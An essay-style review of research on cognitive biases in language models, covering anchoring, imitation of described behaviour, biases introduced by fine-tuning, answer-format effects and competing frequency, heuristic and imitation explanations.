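With both kinds combined, individual models were anchored on 22% to 61% of questions. The two columns use different criteria, so figures within a row are only roughly comparable, but the trend down the right-hand column is steep. The smallest models were very susceptible to slot-machine anchors, while the largest mostly ignored them but still followed many comparisons. A crude tendency to reuse any number in the prompt would fit the small models better than the large ones.

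The figures for irrelevant numbers probably overstate anchoring, though. The criterion ignores direction, so a model whose estimate fell after a high number would count as anchored. Random variation between sampled answers also increases the average change, which could inflate the figures for models whose answers vary widely.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a better control for irrelevant numbers in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one, the right answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number. The control version replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

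They measured the log-odds of the right answer against the option that matched the anchor, with and without the anchor in the prompt. This is the comparison in the cancellation argument, except that the baseline is a prompt with no anchor. It also cancels any fixed bias toward particular option letters. The anchor lowered the log-odds of the right answer in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

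After a high anchor, the log-odds of the right answer fell by an average of 2.29 in the base Qwen model, so the odds fell by a factor of about 10. In the base Llama model the average fall was 0.31, a factor of about 1.4. The falls were larger in the instruction-tuned versions, at 7.10 for Qwen and 1.41 for Llama. Since both base models showed the effect, pretraining alone is enough to produce some anchoring, though post-training can evidently make it stronger.

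Owusu and colleagues then looked for the circuit through which the number affects the answer. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. They ranked connections by their estimated effect on the log-odds and tested whether the top-ranked ones could recover the difference between the anchored and control prompts. The circuits for low and high anchors lay in nearly identical layers, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor largely worked for the other.

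This supports the idea of a reusable procedure, because there would be little reason to expect low and high anchors to share a circuit if the model had merely memorised which answers go with which numbers. But every question in the experiment had the same format, so the result does not show that the circuit operates when a model anchors in a conversation or a price negotiation, let alone that it contributes to other biases.

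### When the size of the number hardly matters

If anchoring comes from adjusting too little, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, a lower anchor should give a lower estimate. A study of models as judges found a case in which a lower anchor did not give a lower estimate.

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The prompt gave no history in one condition and described the text as a revision in another. In the anchored condition, it also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.0, the mark needed for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in the anchored condition than with no history. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear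 effect.

The researchers then examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities on a creative-writing text that they chose because it showed a strong effect. With no history, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to "5" as the first digit of the score and 0.07 to "4". In the anchored condition, the probability of "4" was almost exactly 1. Changing the earlier score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made practically no difference.

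A sign that the text had done badly before was enough to lower its average score from 5.00 to 4.36, and how badly it had done hardly mattered. This looks like a response triggered by a cue. It could be a shortcut ("rejected once, so not excellent"), but it isn't adjustment from a starting value. The pattern isn't typical. On a summarisation text, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, which is closer to ordinary anchoring.

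It is also unclear which cue in the prompt caused the change. The anchored prompt added an attempt number as well as a score, and Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run a version with an irrelevant number in the same place. The judges may not have made a mistake in reasoning, either. The earlier scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine, and a human marker who trusted a colleague's low mark might sensibly lower their own.

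### Confidence, warnings and reasoning

Finally, the effect must vary as it does in people. Confidence is the most informative condition so far. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Anchoring therefore depends on how strongly the model favours its current answer, right or wrong, and cannot be explained by a lack of knowledge alone.

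This resembles human anchoring, but a Bayesian account predicts it too. Suppose a model treats the anchor as weak evidence, enough to multiply the odds of a nearby number by 5. If the model favoured its own answer over that number by 100 to 1, it still favours it by 20 to 1, and the probability of its answer falls only from 99% to 95%. If it favoured its answer by 2 to 1, the nearby number is now ahead by 5 to 2. The anchor adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, but only the unsure model changes its answer. The Bayesian account needs no special procedure for uncertain questions, so the confidence result does not favour the heuristic account over it. Any mechanism that adds a roughly fixed amount to the log-odds of numbers near the anchor would have the same effect.

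Warnings and instructions often fail with models, as they do with people. When Huang, Bie and colleagues told two models to think carefully before answering, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Supplying background knowledge, which should reduce uncertainty, did not reliably help, and in Llama-3.1-8B the share of questions anchored by irrelevant numbers rose from 29.0% to 62.2%. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores when it graded the summarisation text. The size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the average drop was about as large as before (0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning).

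Psychologists often explain anchoring with a theory that distinguishes a fast, automatic judgement from a slower, effortful correction. If models had counterparts to these two processes, reasoning before answering should reduce anchoring. The results conflict. The two reasoning models that Huang, Bie and colleagues tested had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions, at 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o's share was only slightly higher, at 27%. When GPT-4.1 had to analyse the summarisation text step by step before scoring it, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

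### Other biases and everyday reasoning

If models use general shortcuts, they should show more than one bias, and across many subjects. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, framing and representativeness. They wrote 220 scenarios with blanks for details such as a job, a tool or a percentage, then filled in each scenario 25 ways. The models gave the answer associated with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

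Because the details varied, memory of famous test questions cannot explain all of this. The percentages are harder to interpret, since Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers instead of comparing answers with and without the cue. A model choosing at random would also pick the biased option some of the time. In some scenarios, the supposedly biased choice is not clearly an error. In one example, a person counts as biased for taking 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average, although many sensible people would do the same.

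*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compares models with people more closely. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 433 items to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open and four closed. The items describe small everyday events rather than testing classic biases, and the task is to choose the likelier of two ways to fill a blank. In one item, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. It should get colder, but people and models tend to choose "warmer".

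People chose correctly 71% of the time, and the models tended to do worse on the items that people found difficult. Gemma-4-12B matched the human data best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and human accuracy across item types. People in a second group often repeated their errors when they saw an item again, so carelessness was not the main cause.

Small changes in content had large effects. In another set of items, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. This fits the three parts of a heuristic quite well. The cue is the stove and the stew, the shortcut is to expect the usual result, and the circumstance that makes the shortcut wrong is that the stew is on the table.

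Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether common wording could explain the agreement between people and the open models. They controlled for the frequency of each item's three-word sequences and for how improbable the text is under GPT-2. The coefficient linking model and human performance on individual items fell only from 0.027 to 0.026. This is good evidence against an explanation based on input probability, but not against the frequency account as a whole. Both controls measure the text of the item, not how common "warmer" is as an answer or how often stoves, stew and warming occur together in text.

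Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause inside the models by examining attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether an object is a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation that determines the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the models' agreement with people more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads or a random selection. It also reduced accuracy more, so some of the lost agreement may come from general damage to the model.

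The best models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, answered 90% and 87% of the items correctly, well above the human average. They matched people less closely than some weaker models did because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan interpret their results as showing that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. This interpretation supports the claim that cues drive the errors, but it weakens the distinction between a heuristic and a learned association. The dispute with the frequency account depends partly on that distinction.

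### What else could produce a cue effect

Simple repetition is the most serious alternative explanation to a human-like anchoring procedure. A number that has just appeared in a text may be more likely to appear again, and this alone would pull answers towards the anchor.

Some of Valencia-Clavijo's results look exactly like a procedure triggered by a cue. With the high anchor, Llama-2-7B's average answer was within six points of the anchor on all ten prompts outside the control. On the question about EU members, where the true figure is about 14%, anchors of 30 and 85 produced averages of 30.9 and 84.2, an anchoring index of 0.97. The model stayed much closer to its anchors than Tversky and Kahneman's participants did to the number on the wheel.

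Results for other models are more ambiguous. After an anchor of 65, Gemma-2B's average answers were between 51 and 55. The model may have adjusted downwards from the anchor, or it may have put some extra probability on 65 and left the rest spread over other numbers. An average can't distinguish these possibilities, but if the model adjusts, numbers between its original estimate and the anchor should become more probable even though they never appear in the prompt.

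The measure used by Owusu and colleagues has a similar limitation. It compares the right answer with the option that states the anchor, so it would register an effect even if the model only favoured a number it had seen one extra time. Shared circuits for low and high anchors do not rule out this explanation, because a general mechanism for repeating numbers would also use the same circuits for both.

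Repetition may also explain effects that involve no numbers. In another experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three categories and showed it a wrong label from a supposed earlier evaluation. The model had classified 167 messages correctly without the label, but it gave 17 of them the wrong label after seeing it. Categories have no scale to adjust along, so the model must have been repeating the label or deferring to it. But repetition cannot explain why the same model wrote "4" after earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Psychologists' tests for anchoring may well be detecting several different effects in language models.

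How anchoring works in people is also unsettled. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) rejected the idea that people start at the anchor and adjust. In their selective accessibility model, which Huang, Bie and colleagues describe, considering an anchor brings to mind information consistent with it, and people then base their estimate on whatever comes to mind most easily. A person asked whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords would think of reasons it might have many. If that is right, much human anchoring involves no adjustment procedure, and a language model in which one piece of text makes related text more probable would already resemble people in the most important respect.

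## A third account: imitation of described behaviour, and biases added by fine-tuning

A model may look biased because it imitates behaviour described in news stories, forum posts and research papers. This explanation requires neither a common answer in the training text nor a learned shortcut. Post-training can also strengthen a bias or add one that the pretrained model did not show.

### Copying other people's choices

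Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy choices that a prompt attributes to people. They ran GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B for 100 separate sessions each per condition, with no shared memory between sessions. They told the models that people like one of two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, better than the other, and that the exchange rate was one to one. In one condition, people preferred 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example, and the other condition swapped the names.

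The models then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a sure payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. Because the two currencies have the same value, the currency of the sure payment should make no difference. Yet the models took the payment more often when it was in the popular currency. The two cases differed by 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

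The models copied the popular preference less often when doing so lowered their average payoff. They followed it in 37.5% of sessions when the sure payment was 10 units, equal to the lottery's average value, but in only 17.0% when the payment was 5 units.

Following the crowd can be sensible, since people may have a good reason that the prompt leaves out. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second version in which people's choices revealed no preference between the currencies. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally and wanted more money would. The choice shows only that a Tana is not worth more than 12/11 of a Tenit to them. The models still favoured the chosen currency, with an effect size of 0.72, and GPT-4o's written answers described the choices as a preference in every session.

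The prompt's wording may partly explain that misreading. Both versions also stated that "people tend to treat them differently", which encourages a reader to look for a preference in the examples. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give the task to people, who might have misread it in the same way.

As with anchoring, a fixed output prior cannot explain these results, but a simple word association could. In the examples, the chosen currency always comes first, just after the word "prefer", so a model could link that currency with liking without working out what people want.

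### Loss aversion in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether models copy behaviour that a text presents as a bias. They used loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The usual measure is λ (lambda), the weight of losses relative to gains. A λ of 1 means equal weights, and a λ of 2 means that losing $1 matters as much as winning $2.

The models had to accept or reject bets on a fair coin. A win always paid $6, while the possible loss rose from $2 to $7 across the bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ from the point at which a model stopped accepting. If it accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused $5, λ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

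Before making these choices, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking, giving gains more weight than losses. GPT-4o's average λ was about 1.24 after the loss-averse description and 1.07 after the gain-seeking one. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93. The models copied an experiment with 43 participants as closely as one with 10,583, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave.

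In the last study, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis, a paper that pools the results of earlier research. With no paper, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who report a λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, and 1.04 after the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who report 1.07. When it read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 for Brown and colleagues and 1.08 for Yechiam and Zeif. Qwen responded in the same direction but much less, with a λ of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

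So a paper that described loss aversion as a departure from rational choice made GPT-4o more loss averse. But the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A paper about other people's bets contains little relevant information except what those people did, so the models may have been following the instruction. The fictitious experiment is better evidence of copying because its prompt had no such instruction.

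Copying also depended on how the models gave their answers. When GPT-4o decided on all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reported behaviour affected its choices only where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so that accepting and rejecting had the same average payoff.

### From the prompt to the training text

Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments support this for papers in the prompt. Under the imitation account, models also acquire biases from descriptions in their training text. This is an inference, because Yechiam and Tarabeih supplied all the descriptions in the prompt and did not train a model. A paper may have less influence as one of a vast number of training documents than as the only relevant text in a prompt.

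GPT-4o's choices without a paper in the prompt give a reason for doubt. Loss aversion has been a famous finding for decades, so the training text almost certainly contains many descriptions of it. If GPT-4o copied them as readily as it copied the prompt, it should have been clearly loss averse even without the paper. Yet its λ was only 1.09. A model that accepted every favourable bet and refused the even one would score 1.10 by the same method, so GPT-4o showed hardly any loss aversion. Qwen leaned slightly towards gain seeking.

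This does not refute imitation from training text, because post-training may have weakened a tendency that the models learned earlier. Researchers could test the idea directly by training two models on text that differs only in whether it describes the bias. The imitation account more easily explains responses to famous test questions, because a model may have memorised their published answers.

### Biases that appear after tuning

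If the frequency of an answer in pretraining text causes a bias, the base model should already show it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions on three biases. In the decoy effect, one of two options becomes more popular when a third option is added that is clearly worse than it. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher average payoff. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

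The researchers paired each test with a control that lacked the feature expected to cause the bias. In one certainty test, the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. In the control, it chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The first option has the higher average payoff in both cases. The bias score is the proportion of second-option answers in the test minus the proportion in the control. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as the human one.

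The belief-bias scores compare accuracy on two kinds of argument. The first kind is about real things, and its believability agrees with the logic, so relying on belief gives the right answer. The second is about invented things such as "zint" and "thade", where belief doesn't help.

| Bias | GPT-3 base → DaVinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
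| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose after tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. When the decoy favoured the more expensive product, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.24 in Mistral but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 in T5.

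Taken at face value, these results count against pretraining frequency as the cause. Frequency in the fine-tuning data could still be the cause, and Itzhak and colleagues suggest that similar questions and answers may be common in the instruction and feedback data.

However, a score near zero does not prove that a base model lacks the bias. A model whose answers don't depend on the content of the question will answer the test and the control similarly, and so score about zero. The GPT-3 base model came close to this on the decoy questions, where it chose the last option almost every time. On the belief questions, the more accurate of the three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were also more biased, perhaps because a model must partly follow an argument before the conclusion can mislead it.

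When the researchers first showed the Mistral base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's original score. The examples contained no gambles, so they probably brought out a tendency that pretraining had already produced. The other base models' scores stayed low.

The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently. They took the tuned models' answers from the generated text, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, after correcting for how probable each answer was following the bare word "Answer:". That correction removes much of the output prior, which the frequency account relies on. The correction probably does not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model, since small trials on tuned models gave similar results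 with and without it.

### Saying no to both questions

The imitation account has more difficulty explaining a bias that people do not share. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, and a yes–no bias, in which the answer depends on how the question is phrased. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. It is inconsistent to answer "no" to both "Do you leave to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?"

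*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. In the first, 285 people and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer. People did not show this yes–no bias. Both biases appeared again when Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

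The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version had neither, nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what its developer and users considered good behaviour.

Centaur is a more informative comparison than the pretrained model, which would show neither bias if it answered these questions almost at random. The near-zero scores in *Instructed to Bias* have the same weakness. Centaur's tuning had prepared it for experimental questions, yet it did not lean towards "no", which suggests that something specific to chatbot tuning caused that bias. The result also counts against the idea that the models were copying people, because neither the people in the study nor Centaur, which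 was tuned on human data, showed this bias. Imitation could explain some omission bias, which is common in people, but not why the models showed more of it than people did.

### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows whether its answers changed, but not how much the result depends on the pretrained model. To separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They ran each pairing three times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of examples.

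The researchers tested the resulting 12 tuned models on 32 biases. An OLMo model tuned on Flan should have biases similar to those of a T5 model tuned on Flan if the instruction data determines them, or to those of the other OLMo models if the pretrained model does.

Overall, the models grouped by pretraining. The average scores for four of the biases show both this pattern and an exception:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
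|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect is a change in choice when the same facts are worded differently, for example as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". It was about four times as strong in OLMo as in T5, whichever dataset the researchers used for fine-tuning. Loss aversion depended on the dataset instead, and appeared only in the models tuned on Tulu-2.

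To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers used several measures of how well the models form groups. One of them, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap heavily. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Grouping by pretraining clearly scored higher, but 0.104 is still low. On average, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining.

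Chance explains some of the overlap. Three T5 models tuned on Flan, differing only in their random seed, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, a tendency to favour one's own group. *Instructed to Bias* compares one base model with one tuned version, so a difference between them could come from chance variation in training rather than from an effect of tuning.

The researchers found the same grouping by pretraining in six versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. This strengthens the evidence because Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are at least about the same size, whereas OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training text, any of which could have produced the grouping.

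These results do not contradict those of Cheung and colleagues. The cross-tuning experiment compared only tuned models, so it shows which of them resemble each other, not whether the biases were visible before tuning. OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 on belief bias for valid arguments before tuning, but their scores moved in opposite directions afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias, which pretraining creates and tuning brings out. They also swapped only instruction data, whereas Maier blamed tuning towards what the developer and users judged to be good behaviour.

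A bias that follows the pretrained model fits the frequency account but does not prove it. Biases would also group by pretrained model if pretraining taught the model a shortcut or exposed it to descriptions of biased people. The training text of both OLMo and T5 is public, so researchers could check whether corpus counts predict which biases each model shows, but the cross-tuning experiment did not include such counts. OLMo's negative belief scores are hard to explain under the imitation and heuristic accounts as well as the frequency account, because they run in the opposite direction to the human bias.

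### Answer order, answer words and tokens

Some apparent biases come from how a test presents its options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that such effects had distorted earlier results, and that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

Answers to yes–no questions are especially hard to interpret because each one combines a judgement, a word and a place in the list of options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated their effects by reversing the question, changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. All 23 configurations of the ten recent models tested showed at least one such effect.

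On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the option printed last. Its bias towards affirming or rejecting the proposition itself was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no overall bias, at −0.08, but when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", its bias towards the affirmative judgement was 0.42.

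Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" looks much like an output prior, since the model favours the word regardless of the question. But the frequency of "no" in pretraining text probably doesn't explain this bias, because the later Claude Sonnet 5 had the strongest bias towards "yes" of all the configurations. For frequency to explain both, the two models' training texts would have to differ greatly in how often they use these very common words. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference cannot come from the frequency of either word, because it persisted when the answers were letters, numbers or symbols.

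Position effects can also look like a heuristic. If the tempting answer always comes last, a model that favours the last option will appear to use the heuristic. Averaging the results over different option orders removes this problem, but not a preference for the affirmative judgement, which stays the same in every order.

Itzhak and colleagues list tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, among the features of pretraining that may contribute to biases. Developers usually build the token vocabulary from frequent strings, so a common number may be one token while a rarer neighbour takes two. If a model handles single tokens more reliably, it will do better on common numbers even if it doesn't prefer them as answers or round to them. Comparing only answers with the same number of tokens, as McCoy and colleagues did in their acronym test, controls for this difference.

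## Where the explanations conflict and where they do not

When a program always picks a language model's most probable next token, explaining an error by saying "it answered 30 because 30 was more probable" is circular, because the same explanation would have fit 29 if the model had answered 29. Careless versions of the frequency account fail for this reason, but a careful version can avoid the problem.

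### When "more probable" explains nothing

The statement confuses P(output | input) with the output prior, P(output). The model bases its choice on P(output | input), so citing that probability only repeats that the model gave that answer. The output prior can explain something because researchers can measure it without looking at the model's answers, and the measurement might not match them. For example, "29" could have turned out to be more common in text than "30".

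Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. They say this is presumably because 30 is more common in natural text. That explanation isn't circular, since anyone can check how often each number appears in a corpus without running GPT-4. But 30 is also a rounder number, which might explain the difference instead.

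A less obvious kind of circularity comes from choosing what to count after seeing the model's answer. A researcher could count "30" in all web text, only where it follows the words "how many", or only in sentences about lists. With enough options, one of the counts will probably favour whatever the model wrote. Choosing what to count before looking at the answers prevents this.

The imitation account, like the heuristic account, is informative only if it predicts more than the error itself. People have written about nearly every kind of human error, so a researcher can usually find a passage that a model might have copied.

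### Narrow and broad frequency accounts

In its narrow form, the frequency account is that a model has a fixed preference for answers that are common in text, which adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds whatever the question. This is easy to test because, if it is right, errors should lean towards the same common answers across many questions and become rarer as the evidence for the right answer gets stronger. But a fixed preference cannot make an estimate rise and fall with a number in the question, as the algebra of anchoring showed.

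The broad form of the frequency explanation covers any regularity in text that links questions to answers. For example, if large numbers tend to appear near other large numbers, a question containing 65 will make large answers more probable than a question containing 10 would, which could produce anchoring.

The halo effect can have an explanation of the same kind. People who have a good impression of one of someone's traits, such as their looks, tend to judge their other traits favourably too, such as their kindness. A language model could show the same pattern because documents usually keep a consistent tone. More praise is likely to follow a flattering description, and a model can predict this without any belief about how looks relate to character.

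The broad account fits too many outcomes to predict whether an anchor will influence a model's answer. Pretraining consists entirely of learning regularities in text, so everything a base model does reflects them in some way, including its correct answers and any heuristics it has learned. If a model ignored the anchor, a defender of the broad account could point out that many documents contain unrelated numbers.

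Naming a particular regularity solves much of this problem because it gives predictions that could fail. If consistent tone causes the halo effect, the effect should be about as strong for a lawnmower as for a person, and an unrelated gloomy paragraph placed before a flattering description should lower the rating. Measuring the regularity is even better. Razeghi and colleagues did this by counting how often a number appears near the correct product.

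Once someone has named the regularity, however, the broad account may no longer compete with the heuristic account. The consistent-tone explanation has all three parts of a heuristic: a cue (the tone of the description), a procedure (carrying that tone over into the next judgement), and a case where the cue misleads (a good-looking person who is unkind). The regularity in the text explains where the heuristic came from.

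The boundary with imitation is also unclear. Writers may keep a consistent tone partly because they show the halo effect themselves, for example when a novelist makes the handsome character kind. A model trained on such novels would learn a regularity that a human bias helped to create, even if no document describes the bias.

### Why a bias exists and how a model computes it

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the explanations answer different questions. The neuroscientist Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires explanations at three levels.

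The top level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it satisfies what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers how the machine adds, which includes a way of representing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the units first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register on different hardware, and another machine could reach the same totals by a different algorithm.

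Ku and colleagues distinguish computational, algorithmic and implementation levels of analysis, and they place McCoy and colleagues' work on next-word prediction at the computational level. A heuristic is a procedure, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. "GPT-4 answers 30 because 30 is common in text" and "GPT-4 estimates the length of the list and gives a nearby round number" can therefore both be true. Training on text full of round numbers could have produced a rounding procedure.

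McCoy and colleagues also draw on the psychologist John Anderson, who described the problem a mind solves by its goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. For a language model, they take these to be the training task, the training text and the network's architecture. Text frequency is part of the environment, only one of the three. Two networks with different architectures trained on the same text could still make different errors.

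In the dispute about biases, "algorithm" means the procedure that the trained model runs when it answers. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), some earlier work instead applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so that the algorithm was the method used to train the network. The trained model's procedure is also the hardest part to observe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers understand the physical basis of these models very well, unlike that of brains, but that the procedure behind a decision remains obscure.

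Ku and colleagues suggest looking for the procedure a model uses by studying where its answers depart from the ideal solution to its problem. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke such rules in ways that resembled human judgements. These departures need an explanation at the algorithmic level, but the resemblance doesn't show that people and GPT-4 use the same algorithm.

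Explanations at different levels can still conflict. If a model's errors tend towards rare answers, a fixed preference for common ones cannot explain them, whatever procedure the model uses. Marr also warned that some phenomena have an explanation at only one or two levels. Afterimages, the shapes people see after staring at a light bulb, come mainly from the physical mechanism of vision. A model's bias could likewise come from the mechanics of training or the format of a test, without the model using any shortcut.

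### Frequency in theories of human judgement

Some of psychologists' best-known theories of heuristics rely on frequency, which also weakens the contrast between a statistical machine and a person who uses heuristics.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because repetition strengthens associations in memory, which makes frequent things easier to recall. It leads to errors when something other than frequency makes recall easy or hard.

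Tversky and Kahneman's account of illusory correlation closely resembles a broad frequency account. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Loren Chapman, people saw various word pairs equally often but later reported that "lion" had appeared with "tiger" more often than with "eggs". Tversky and Kahneman argue that people rely on the strength of the association between the words, which may date from before the experiment. The error resembles GPT-4's decoding of "owl" as "own", because in both cases a familiar combination replaces the one that was presented.

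Another of Tversky and Kahneman's results counts against frequency as an explanation. They asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to recall words that begin with K than words with K in third place. A system that tracked how often letters occur in each position would get this right, so the human error must come from how people search their memory. If a model made the same mistake, letter counts would not explain it, but imitation might, since the result is famous.

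Wording can also change which heuristic people use. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that take one symbol from every row. Paths with five Xs and one O are the most common, at 40%, compared with 33% for paths with six Xs. Yet 54 of the 73 thought six Xs were more common, presumably because such paths are easy to trace. Another 82 people got the same problem in terms of cards, where six players each draw from a deck that is five-sixths X and one-sixth O. Of these, 71 correctly judged five Xs and one O to be more common, a reversal that a fixed preference for one answer could not produce. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the card version led people to judge by resemblance to the deck.

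Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, went further and derived several biases from frequencies outside the laboratory. In their theory, people have no internal scale for the value of money, time or probability. To judge an amount, a person draws a sample of other amounts from memory and the current situation, checks whether each is larger or smaller, and counts the results. The subjective value is the relative rank:

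r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of items in the sample, including the one being judged, and R is that item's rank, counting up from the worst. Suppose someone compares a payment of £250 with remembered payments of £10, £20, £60, £300 and £1,200. The payment ranks fourth of six, so its value is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling it to £500 raises the value only to 0.8.

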